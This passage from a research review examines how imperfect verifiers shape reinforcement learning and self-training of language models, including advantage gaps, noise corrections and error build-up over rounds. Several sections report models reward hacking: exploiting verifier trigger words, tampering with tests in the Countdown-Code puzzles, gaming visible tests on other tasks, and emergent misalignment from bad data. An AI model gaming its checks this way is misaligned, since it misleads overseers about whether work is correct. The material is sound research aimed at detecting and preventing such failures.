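The formula J/σ may explain why the two studies reach different conclusions. For a given J, the gap is larger when σ is smaller, which happens when nearly all rewards are the same. False rejections keep nearly all rewards at 0 on hard tasks, and false acceptances keep nearly all of them at 1 on easy tasks. If the verifier makes only one kind of error, the formula gives a larger gap for false rejections when fewer than half of the outputs are correct, and for false acceptances when more than half are.

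Rad and colleagues' model started at a success rate of 12.8%. At that rate, the average advantage gap for groups of eight is about 0.75 with their false rejections and 0.60 with their false acceptances. At 65%, which is typical of Zhou and colleagues' training, the gap is about 1.40 with their false rejections and 1.51 with their false acceptances. These differences fit this explanation but are small, and neither study varied the success rate to test it. Rad and colleagues instead relate their result to a formula for late training, but that formula predicts faster learning without false rejections, which is the opposite of what they found.

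The same calculation can help choose a threshold. For groups of eight, the advantage gap is about 1.9 to 2.6 times J, so J matters much more than σ. At a base rate of 20%, the three hypothetical settings from the first section have gaps of about 1.6 (lenient), 1.5 (medium) and 1.1 (strict). The order is the same at base rates of 2% and 50%. If the errors are random, the Youden threshold is a reasonable starting point for a reward, even though it's a poor default for a filter when most outputs are wrong.

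### When errors affect a whole group

J also doesn't measure whether errors occur together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, with 16 outputs per group. In their main experiment, they reversed the test results of entire groups at random. With up to a 20% chance of reversal, the average score on 90 validation problems stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% reached without errors. It was 2 points lower at 30% and fell sharply once the chance reached 40%.

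These estimates are less precise than they look. At 20%, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from using only 90 problems.

Reversing every verdict in a group multiplies each advantage in it by −1. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average update is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one, so it still points in the right direction. Errors on individual outputs instead distort the comparisons within a group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 10% of individual outputs, the best score averaged 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they reversed 10% of whole groups. J was 0.8 in both cases. The 86.4% average comes from only two runs.

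They also tried 25 combinations of false rejection and false acceptance rates, with each rate ranging from 5% to 50%. Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues as recommending precision over recall, as do Zhou and colleagues. But in the current version of their paper, Plesner and colleagues say that their experiment can't establish such a preference.

The problem is how the experiment produced errors. For each group, the software decided at random whether to reject all the correct results and, separately, whether to accept all the wrong ones. Every reward in the group became 0 if it did only the first, or 1 if it did only the second, so the model learned nothing about correctness from that group. If it did both, all the advantages were reversed. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the learning signal unchanged, apart from a penalty for bad formatting that doesn't solve the problem.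 The experiment also had essentially one run per combination.

In a more realistic test, Plesner and colleagues had language models predict whether the code would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87.1%, close to the 90.0% reached by running the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 70.4%, then fell to 65.2% while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. The falling score and rising reward are consistent with the model learning to produce wrong code that the judge accepts, but one run per judge isn't enough to be certain of the cause.

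### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility directly. It defines systematic errors as those that depend on a property of the task or the output, such as a certain word. The model can learn to trigger or avoid these errors, so T and F change during training.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimal numbers, using a variant of GRPO. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then gave the verifier specific faults.

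Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. One verifier rejected correct answers that used a common piece of mathematical formatting, and the models learned to leave it out. Another rejected every answer in English, so it rejected almost all correct answers at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

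A model can work around a false rejection only if it has another way to get a correct answer accepted. If a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't learn from its rewards in that subject. False rejections can also lower the final result when training time is limited. Gupta and Joshi report that *TinyV* raised a model's score from 51.8 to 54.5 by correcting an ordinary answer matcher's false rejections.

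Systematic false acceptances had more varied effects. One verifier accepted answers close to the right number. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy stopped improving. Others accepted any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it but mostly kept its correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code and made up the result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect verifier.

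Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call conditional advantage. They take all outputs that contain the trigger, calculate the advantage a perfect verifier would give each of them, and average the results. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are better than the model's other attempts. They tested this with many three-token phrases as triggers, and the results broadly followed this pattern:

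| Trigger before training | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy reaches a plateau | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | Trigger spreads and accuracy reaches a plateau | Trigger becomes rarer and does little harm |

J can't predict this kind of collapse. The word-triggered verifiers accepted every correct answer, so T was 1 and J was never negative, but accuracy still fell to almost zero with "python". Rad and colleagues' formula assumes that all wrong outputs are equally likely to be accepted, whereas these verifiers accepted only the wrong outputs that contained the trigger, and accepted all of those. The same trigger also earns a reward on every task, while the model has to work out a different correct answer for each one.

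A low F before training is no protection either. If 1% of wrong outputs contain a trigger, F is 0.01 and J is 0.99, but F can approach 1 once the model learns to use the trigger. Reducing the initial error rate can even lower final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. It made fewer errors at first, but both models ended up less accurate than with the original verifier, probably because the one-sided errors taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

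These faults were artificial and the task was simple, but similar failures happen with real judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept phrases that usually introduce reasoning. A model trained against it ended up writing "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. In another experiment with a judge, five of ten training runs on competition maths collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

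Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show mathematically in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a developer can observe during such training, including the reward, is not in general enough to detect errors the verifier accepts. Developers therefore need to audit correctness separately.

Egashira and colleagues also used a perfect verifier for some training steps. When they used it for one step in ten, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it for every second step. The models usually kept producing the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning, so the imperfect verifier accepted everything and the useful learning came from the perfect one.

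### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Systematic false acceptances don't always lead to a plateau or collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. It compared a reward based on the original tests, about three per task, with one based on about 105 different tests per task. The study fixed its main comparison and its criterion for an acceptable loss (less than 1.5 points) before the experiment. It used five random seeds for each reward and scored the resulting models on held-out tasks with the larger kind of test suite.

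After 400 steps, the model trained with the larger suites led by only 0.20 points, with an upper 95% limit of 0.75 points. But the original tests made training look more successful than it was by giving rewards 8.37 points higher. Comparisons with two other small models also met the criterion.

If one of these test suites accepts a wrong program once, it accepts that program every time, so the errors are systematic. But each gap in the tests is specific to one task. A wrong formula that passes the tests for one problem usually earns no reward on the next, whereas the word "python" worked everywhere in Egashira and colleagues' experiment. The model also didn't converge on one way of exploiting a gap. On the task with the most confirmed errors, all 55 accepted wrong programs were different.

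Leaky tests may still do some harm on the tasks they affect. On 47 held-out tasks whose original tests were known to be leaky, the model trained with the larger suites was 1.60 points ahead. This result was exploratory, depended heavily on five tasks, and did not clearly recur in the other two models.

The overall result is also less reassuring because the models learned so little. They improved by less than 3 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and less than 2 on a second benchmark, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might also find verifier errors they can exploit on many tasks.

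### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If errors are random and a developer knows their rates, the developer can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods.

The first, called the backward correction, replaces the reward with one that is right on average. The average reward is F for a wrong output and F + J for a correct one, so subtracting F and dividing by J restores the averages to 0 and 1:

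corrected reward = (reward − F) / J

Suppose T is 0.90 and F is 0.30, so J is 0.60. An accepted output gets a reward of (1 − 0.30)/0.60 = 1.17, and a rejected one gets −0.30/0.60 = −0.50. Correct outputs then average a reward of 0.90 × 1.17 − 0.10 × 0.50 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.30 × 1.17 − 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.

A small J makes these rewards extreme. With a T of 0.50 and an F of 0.40, an accepted output gets 6 and a rejected one gets −4. The averages are still right, but individual updates become very noisy.

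The second method, the forward correction, needs only the false rejection rate. It reweights the updates so that they point in the right direction on average. For example, it can give accepted outputs a weight of 1 − T and rejected ones a weight of −T. Correct outputs then have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones an average of −J, so training moves away from wrong outputs even if the developer doesn't know F. Developers can estimate the false rejection rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based matcher rejects.

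Both corrections have to come after GRPO has calculated the advantages, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation would otherwise cancel them.

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected correct answers because of their format. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' methods gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses a related method that estimates a single pair of error rates from a small labelled set and assumes J is positive. This method gained up to 6.7 points on maths with reward models.

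These corrections are limited because they assume that errors depend only on whether an output is correct. Under that assumption, errors mainly shrink the learning signal, and Egashira and colleagues describe one such correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. The correction can't distinguish a wrong output that contains a trigger from a correct output, because both have the same reward. When researchers replaced answer keys with a model's own wrong answers, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against errors that a model can learn to trigger. The error rates can also go out of date as the model changes, and one pair of rates can't represent a verifier whose error rates differ between easy and hard tasks.

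*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids estimating the verifier's error rates. It is meant for verifiers that are reliable when they reject an output but not when they accept one, and it trains the model away from rejected outputs without treating accepted ones as correct. Its weakness is that a rejection is evidence of what to avoid but not of what to do instead.

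Moya and colleagues supply the missing information by auditing some of the outputs to check whether they are really correct. This feedback makes correct outputs more likely and accepted errors less likely, but only if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for the errors. In their experiments, including one with a language model, auditing only some of the outputs was enough to reduce accepted errors and increase correctness.

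## How accepted errors grow or die out over repeated rounds

In a filtering loop, the next model trains on the wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and may then produce more like them. An error becomes rarer each round if the verifier accepts it less often than correct outputs, and more common if the verifier accepts it more often, even if it starts out very rare. A stricter threshold can make an error of the second kind spread faster.

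### When all wrong outputs are equally likely to pass

The simplest version of the loop assumes that each new model exactly reproduces the mix of outputs it trained on. The new model's base rate is then the precision of the last training set. The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. The verifier keeps a share T of the correct outputs and a share F of the wrong ones, so

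new odds = old odds × T/F

The verifier in the first section's example has a T of 0.90 and an F of 0.10, so the odds of a correct answer rise ninefold each round. A model that starts at 20% correct reaches 69% after one round, 95% after two and 99.5% after three. Weaker verifiers also improve the model, but more slowly. The language-model judge with a T of 83.8% and an F of 33.6% multiplies the odds by 2.5 each round, so the same model reaches 38%, 61%, 79% and 91% over four rounds.

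T/F is above 1 whenever J is positive, so in this version of the loop any verifier that is better than chance eventually removes all errors. Rad and colleagues derive the same result for random errors in rewards, again except on tasks that the model never solves.

T/F doesn't usually stay constant, because F tends to rise as models improve, as an earlier section showed. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o mini judge Qwen2.5 models' answers to grade-school maths problems. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. If T were 0.90 for both, T/F would fall from 7.5 to 1.6.

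### When one error always passes

Real verifiers accept some kinds of wrong output far more often than others, so the next step is to give each kind of output its own acceptance rate. If a kind makes up a share s of the model's outputs and the verifier accepts a fraction a of it, then

new share = s × a / yield

After n rounds, each kind of output has a share proportional to its starting share times aⁿ, where a is its acceptance rate. The kind with the highest acceptance rate therefore eventually makes up nearly all of the output, however rare it was at first, as long as the model produces it at all.

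The following numbers are hypothetical. At the equal-cost threshold from the earlier worked example, the verifier accepts 62% of correct outputs and 4.5% of ordinary errors. The model starts with 20% correct outputs, 79% ordinary errors and 1% of an error that the verifier always accepts. The last two columns show what happens when the verifier judges each model's outputs.

| Rounds completed | Correct | Ordinary errors | Always-accepted error | F | Yield |
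|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 6% | 17% |
| 1 | 73% | 21% | 6% | 25% | 52% |
| 2 | 87% | 2% | 11% | 87% | 65% |
| 3 | 83% | 0.1% | 17% | 99% | 69% |
| 4 | 75% | Under 0.1% | 25% | Over 99% | 72% |
| 5 | 65% | Under 0.1% | 35% | Over 99% | 75% |

The loop appears to work for the first two rounds because most early errors are ordinary, and the verifier catches nearly all of them. By the third round, the error that the verifier always accepts makes up most of the remaining errors, and accuracy starts to fall. After ten rounds, only 14% of outputs would be correct.

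The verifier never changes in this example, but F rises from 6% to over 99% because the filter removes the errors it can detect and leaves the others. J falls from 0.56 on the first model's outputs to about −0.25 after two rounds. Someone who audited the verifier on the first model's outputs would have judged it good, but that result would have been badly out of date two rounds later.

The yield keeps rising while accuracy falls. In the idealised loop, the yield always rises, because the average acceptance rate increases each round by the variance in acceptance rates across outputs divided by the current average. A rising yield therefore shows that the model is getting better at passing the verifier, but not necessarily at answering correctly.

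### Why a stricter threshold can speed the takeover

Raising the threshold to stop an error from spreading makes the problem worse if the error still passes. The next table repeats the illustration with the three thresholds from the earlier worked example, all of which always accept the 1% error.

| Threshold | T | Correct after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Always-accepted error overtakes correct outputs |
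|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden | 0.84 | 55% | 83% | 90% | 89% | Round 18 |
| Equal costs | 0.62 | 73% | 87% | 83% | 65% | Round 7 |
| Fivefold cost | 0.31 | 81% | 66% | 37% | 5% | Round 3 |

The strictest threshold gives the best model after one round but by far the worst after five, because rejecting correct outputs increases the share of the training set that contains an error the verifier always accepts. If the verifier accepts a fraction T of correct outputs, each round multiplies the ratio of that error to correct outputs by 1/T. This factor is 1.2 at the Youden threshold and 3.2 at the threshold that treats accepting an error as five times as bad as rejecting a correct output.

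False rejections can therefore do much more damage over many rounds than in Zhou and colleagues' single-round experiments, where other correct programs replaced the rejected ones. If the replacement pool also contains an error the verifier never catches, rejecting correct outputs raises that error's share. If the verifier in the illustration accepted every correct output (T = 1), the error could never grow relative to correct outputs, and accuracy would settle at about 95%.

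A stricter threshold helps if it rejects the error at a higher rate than it rejects correct outputs. Suppose the fivefold-cost threshold accepted only 20% of the troublesome error. With a T of 0.31, the error's odds against correct outputs would fall by about a third each round. A developer therefore needs to know how a new threshold changes the acceptance rate of each common kind of error, because the overall F can improve while the worst error becomes more common relative to correct outputs.

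Real models don't reproduce their training data exactly, and they can carry a habit from one task to another. A trick that gets past the verifier on every task is therefore more dangerous than an error specific to one task, as is also the case with rewards.

### When correct labels can drown out wrong ones

In some settings, training removes errors that the filter has missed. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed a single round in which a model sorts inputs into two classes, a verifier discards some of its labels, and a new model trains on the rest. With unlimited data, the new model is perfectly accurate if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below a breakdown point, and always wrong if it is above:

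breakdown point = 1 / (1 + F/T)

Without a filter, T and F are both 1 and the breakdown point is 50%. With a T of 0.90 and an F of 0.10, it is 90%. If p is the share of correct labels, the condition becomes pT > (1 − p)F, so more than half of the accepted labels must be correct. The language-model judge mentioned above would not meet this condition at a base rate of 20%, where its precision is 38%, but would meet it at 50%, where its precision is 71%.

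The sudden switch from perfect to useless comes from the assumptions. The inputs are real and only the labels are synthetic. The two classes are equally common, and each forms a regular cloud of points. The verifier judges each label independently, with the same error rates for both classes. The new model is a linear classifier, so it has to separate the classes with one straight boundary. If most labels are correct, scattered wrong ones can't change that boundary. A language model, however, can learn several ways of answering at once, so a minority of errors may survive as a minority of its outputs.

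Feng and colleagues also tested verifiers on a transformer that predicts the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. The original model, trained on 200,000 examples, came within 1% of the right answer 20.2% of the time. When it generated 50 candidate answers for each matrix, the best candidate was within 1% in 60.4% of cases, but the one it assigned the highest probability was within 1% in only 19.2%. The model often generated a good answer, but its own probabilities did not reliably identify it, so a verifier has to make the selection.

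New models then trained on up to 10 million of the original model's predictions. The verifiers kept every prediction within 1% of the truth and a fixed share of the others. Without a filter, new models were worse than the original even with 10 million examples. A perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. With 10 million examples, new models began to beat the original at a breakdown point of about 65%, or an F of about 0.54.

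At that F and a base rate of 20%, only about a third of the accepted predictions would be within 1%, but the theory would require more than half. The gap probably arises because a prediction that misses by 2% still has some training value, while a flipped label in the theory is completely wrong.

In a third test, Llama-2-7B wrote news summaries and different verifiers chose which ones to train on. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but was hardly better than random selection as a verifier, while training on the summaries Llama 2 chose from its own output produced a model that beat the original. The measured breakdown points ranked the verifiers in line with these results, so this ratio of T to F was a better guide than a verifier's own skill at summarizing. These experiments all had one round of retraining, so they don't show how errors would build up after that.

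### Convergence to what the verifier prefers

Over many rounds, the loop tends towards whatever the verifier accepts most readily. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved this for a curator who repeatedly sees K outputs and picks one, choosing higher-scoring outputs more often. The next model trains only on the chosen outputs. When K is very large, the probability of an output x changes each round by this rule:

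new probability = old probability × e^r(x) / average of e^r

Here r(x) is the curator's score for x. The recursion is the same as in the takeover example, with e^r in place of the acceptance rate. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises every round until only outputs with the highest available score remain. The result holds for any K of at least 2, but smaller groups slow the process because no output can become more than K times as common in one round.

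The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can reproduce any distribution, and scores with an upper limit. Its strongest version also requires the first model to produce some top-scoring outputs. The proof doesn't require the score to measure quality, so if the outputs the curator scores highest are wrong, the loop converges to them.

Ferbach and colleagues showed the effect with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round the generator made 50,000 images and the filter kept 2,500. When the score was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the score was the probability the classifier gave to its top class for each image. This score was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and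 the mix of images became steadily more uneven.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a verifier whose estimate of the truth is wrong. Their main model is linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The verifier has its own estimate of the weights and accepts a data point if it lies close enough to its prediction. The verifier's bias is the distance between its weights and the true ones, and its strictness is how close a point has to be.

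In the first round, filtering removes random error from fitting the first model on a small real dataset, but it also pulls the new model towards the verifier's weights. If the verifier is fairly accurate and there is enough synthetic data, the reduction in random error is larger than the effect of the pull, and the model improves. Over many rounds, the random error fades but the pull remains. Yi and colleagues prove that the model converges to the verifier's weights, so an unbiased verifier leads it to the truth, while a slightly biased one gives early gains that later stall or reverse. A strongly biased verifier can make the model worse than when it started.

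The verifier's strictness changes how fast this happens but not the final result. In a 60-round simulation with a biased verifier, the model moved to the verifier's weights instead of the true ones, and got there sooner when the verifier was stricter. In the takeover example, the always-accepted error also takes over at all three thresholds.

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the verifier's centre stays fixed, and that the number of accepted examples grows without limit. It also assumes that the synthetic inputs lie along fixed, separate directions, although simulations with random inputs gave similar results. Making this verifier stricter never changes which outputs it ranks highest, unlike tightening a threshold until it catches a particular exploit.

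Yi and colleagues' other experiments are less tidy but broadly agree. They trained a generator of handwritten digits on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images, each time keeping the 10% that a verifier rated most realistic for each digit. The verifier had trained on up to 60,000 real images, many more than the generator. The best run reached a Fréchet Inception Distance (a measure of image quality where lower is better) of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. Quality rose quickly at first and then levelled off. With weaker verifiers it levelled off earlier or declined, and without a verifier it degraded severely.

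A small language model that summarised news improved early in 15 rounds of filtered training and then held steady, while unfiltered training brought no clear gain. The verifier compared each summary with a human-written one, using the same measure as the final test, so the experiment could not show the harm from a verifier that disagrees with that test.

If the verifier changes with the model, the target of the loop can move. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends Ferbach and colleagues' theory to people whose preferences shift as they see the model's outputs, and finds that these shifts change where the loop can settle. Developers who retrain a judge on recent outputs may face a similar problem.

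### Loops with real models

Most published loops run for only a few rounds, and their gains usually shrink from round to round. Zhang ran one of the longer comparisons, five rounds on grade-school maths with a 4-billion-parameter model. It included the answer-only filter, the filter that also checks reasoning, and a majority-vote filter, which keeps solutions whose answer matches the most common one among eight attempts.

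| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Majority vote | 80.5% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 85.1% |
| Right answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Right answer and sound reasoning | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |

Without a filter, T and F would both be 1, so the idealised loop would leave accuracy unchanged. The fall to 73.2% shows that repeated training on a model's own outputs itself lowers accuracy, and a filter has to more than offset that loss.

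The small declines in the middle rows are weaker evidence, because they are about as large as the 1 to 2 points by which measurements varied between evaluations. Only the plateau is clear. False acceptances of wrong answers are unlikely to explain it, since the answer-only filter compares each answer with a key. Zhang attributes the plateau to flawed reasoning. Under the answer-only filter, the share of right answers that also passed the reasoning checks stayed level or fell slightly, while under the stricter filter it rose. That rise is partly expected, because the model was trained on solutions that had passed the same checks, but the higher test accuracy does not depend on those checks.

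The majority-vote filter accepts a wrong answer whenever it is the model's most common answer to a task. Such an error passes every time, as in the takeover example, yet after five rounds this filter was only 0.7 points behind the answer key. The model was already right 80% of the time, so these errors had few tasks to take over, and the vote favours the right answer wherever it is the most common one.

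*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) used a verifier that costs nothing to run and repeated the whole two-round loop four times with different seeds. The share of tasks that the model could solve within eight attempts rose in both rounds. The second round's gain was about a quarter of the first's on the easier tasks and just over half on the harder ones. Performance did not collapse, but two rounds would be too few to reveal a slow buildup of accepted errors.

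When a model checks itself, the plateau can come well below what trusted labels would achieve. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 4B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Its accuracy was 31.0% before training, 40.7% after one round based on its own verdicts, and at best 44.1% after three. A round with trusted labels after one or two self-verified rounds brought it to about 53%. The model still had plenty left to learn from these puzzles, but its own verdicts couldn't teach it. (The training used pairs of accepted and rejected solutions instead of a filter alone, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over.)

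Rajput and colleagues found that a developer who relies on the verifier's own error estimate can miss most of the errors in such a loop. In their system, a small model answers each question, a larger model replaces the answers that the verifier rejects, and the small model trains on the replacements. With a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true error rate of the delivered answers varied between 14% and 32%. The small model got worse, apparently because training on only the hardest cases disrupted it. This was a single run of a loop that trains on corrections, so it is better evidence about monitoring than about how fast accepted errors spread.

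A simulation also tested training on accepted outputs as well as corrections. The verifier accepted everything in one region of the task and judged well elsewhere. After eight rounds, the delivered error had fallen from 33% to 25% with corrections alone and to 30% with accepted outputs included. With a perfect verifier, it was zero. Training on accepted errors slowed the improvement but did not cause errors to take over.

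An error can take over only if it passes the verifier more often than the correct outputs it competes with. If the verifier accepts everything on part of the task, correct and wrong outputs there pass equally often, so filtering leaves their odds unchanged. Learning from the rest of the task can then still correct some of the errors. A verifier that accepts everything on a large part of the task may therefore do less damage over many rounds than one that consistently accepts a particular error slightly more often than correct outputs.

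### Small shares of bad data

Even a training set with very few errors can prepare a model for worse behaviour later. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used arithmetic puzzles that a model could pass either by solving them or by tampering with the test set-up. A hidden check recorded whether the model had solved each puzzle. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and 15,599 passed the visible tests. About 1.2% of those passed by tampering, though no one had asked the model to cheat. The filtered set therefore had a precision of about 98.8%, well above any target in the earlier examples.

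Eight other models trained on the puzzles with reinforcement learning alone, and two learned to cheat. The remaining six then trained on the filtered solutions before going through the same reinforcement learning. By Gupta and Joshi's count, two of the six became cheaters, with cheating rates that peaked at 80% to 90% during training. Two others cheated in fewer than 20% of attempts, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all.

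All six models cheated close to 0% of the time when reinforcement learning began, so an audit of their outputs right after the filtered training would have found almost nothing wrong. The bad examples caused harm only when a later stage rewarded the same behaviour.

Khalifa and colleagues kept each set at 2,000 examples and varied the share that contained cheating (5%, 10% or 20%), to separate its effect from that of the amount of data. Three smaller models generally began cheating sooner when the share was higher. In two of them, the 5% set also led to a lower final cheating rate than the other two sets. The third model reached a rate of about 80% with all three sets, and the share affected only how quickly it got there.

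The behaviour also spread to other programming tasks. After both stages of training, a language-model monitor flagged 38% and 41% of the passing solutions from two Qwen2.5 models as gaming the visible tests, up from 3% and 4% before training. The rate for a third model reached 17%. The models used a different kind of shortcut from the one they had learned, so they seem to have picked up a general tendency to take shortcuts as well as the specific one. The monitor's labels had moderate to substantial agreement with people's, so the exact rates are uncertain.

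Removing the cheating examples before the first stage kept cheating near zero throughout, and the model solved more puzzles than under any other remedy tested. This setup differs from a repeated filtering loop because another model wrote the original solutions and the later stage was reinforcement learning. But an error that always passes has an advantage in both kinds of training, so a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning after a filtering loop has good reason to look for cheating examples first.

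Incorrect training data in one subject area can also affect behaviour unrelated to the training task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in single subject areas and found harmful behaviour well outside them. Good advice in the same areas did not cause this. How broadly the model misbehaved depended on the fraction of the data that was incorrect. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), 10% incorrect data was enough to make GPT-4o clearly less accurate and less safe, and larger shares made it worse.

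These results differ from those of the distillation experiments in which models learned nearly as much from wrong maths solutions as from right ones. The reason is probably that many of the wrong solutions were mostly sound, whereas harmful advice or a rigged test is an example of bad conduct. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) lists buggy code, wrong medical advice and gaming of rewards among the kinds of data that have caused this effect. It also finds that sorting examples into good and bad is too simple, because some contribute much more than others to the wider misbehaviour.

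A single precision figure therefore isn't enough to judge whether an accepted set is safe to train on. Zhou and colleagues found that a few percent of ordinary mistakes reduces the gain from training by a few percent. But a set can be unsafe even if only 1% of its outputs cheat the verifier.

### What slows the build-up

Restarting each round from the base model, as *STaR* does, stops small weight changes from accumulating, but errors can still pass between rounds through the training data, because the latest model generates it. If each new model reproduced its training set exactly, the starting model would make no difference. Real training doesn't fit the data that closely, so each new model keeps some of the base model's behavior.

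A restart limits error growth more when the training set also keeps the accepted outputs from earlier rounds. In the takeover example at the equal-cost threshold, suppose each round adds the same number of accepted outputs to a shared pool and each new model trains on the whole pool. After five rounds, 81% of outputs would be correct, compared with 65% when each model trains only on the latest outputs. The older data dilutes the growing error, but it also preserves some early mistakes that the filter would otherwise have removed.

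Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, restarted training from the base model each round while the pool of training data grew. Qwen3-4B wrote short programs and predicted their output. Programs it got wrong at least once in four tries joined the pool, along with their actual output from an interpreter. Each round trained a new adapter (a small set of added weights) on 300, then 900, then 2,100 programs in total. On a new test of 2,340 programs, accuracy rose from 8.3% to 8.7%, 13.8% and 16.7% over the three rounds.

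Much of that gain came from having more data. A single round of training on 2,100 programs proposed by the base model reached 14.6%. The repeated rounds scored 2.1 points higher, but that difference was inconclusive. All four runs here succeeded on the original exam, compared with two of four in an earlier version without restarts, but several other things changed between the versions. The interpreter supplied correct answers throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether restarting keeps a verifier's errors from spreading.

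Trusted data has a more direct effect, because the verifier's preferences don't shape it. Suppose that correct examples from a trusted source make up a fixed share of every training set. In the idealised loop, once ordinary errors are rare, an always-accepted error that is still uncommon has its share multiplied each round by about

(1 − trusted share) / T

The error dies out if the share of trusted data is larger than the false rejection rate, 1 − T. This takes more than 38% trusted data at the equal-cost threshold and more than 69% at the fivefold-cost threshold. With a T of 0.90, just over 10% is enough. A smaller share limits the error but doesn't remove it. At the equal-cost threshold, for example, the error would level off at 47% of outputs with 20% trusted data. A lower false rejection rate reduces the amount of trusted data needed, which is another reason to avoid unnecessary false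 rejections in a loop with many rounds.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a related result for training that mixes reference data, either real data or outputs from the first model, into every round. Suppose each curated synthetic example is chosen from K outputs. If these examples make up less than 1/K of the training set (less than a quarter when K is four), the model can move only a limited distance from the reference data, however many rounds follow. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, mixing one part curated images with two parts real ones kept the ten classes roughly balanced, while the average score still rose before settling. Reference data therefore protects against drift, but it also limits how far the model can improve beyond that data.

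Trusted examples can sometimes repair damage. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code. Relying on this would be risky, since Khalifa and colleagues' models also looked almost harmless until a later stage brought the cheating out.

Accepting more examples in each successive round reduces random error. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spend Wisely* that if the number stays constant, noise from the finite training sets leaves the model short of the best result with a probability of at least one in four at any point. If the number grows, the model can get as close to the best result as the developer wants. Later rounds need more data because further filtering shrinks the noise from early rounds, while noise from the last round remains in full in the final model. The proof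 depends on regularity conditions, such as a smooth relationship between the training loss and the reward.

They tested this on Llama-3-8B with maths word problems at three levels of difficulty, keeping solutions with the right final answer. Doubling the number of accepted solutions each round gave the best results:

| Accepted solutions per round | Easiest | Medium | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
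| Constant (best result) | 64.0% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Steady increase (best result) | 64.2% | 40.8% | 19.2% |
| Doubling | 65.7% | 47.3% | 20.7% |

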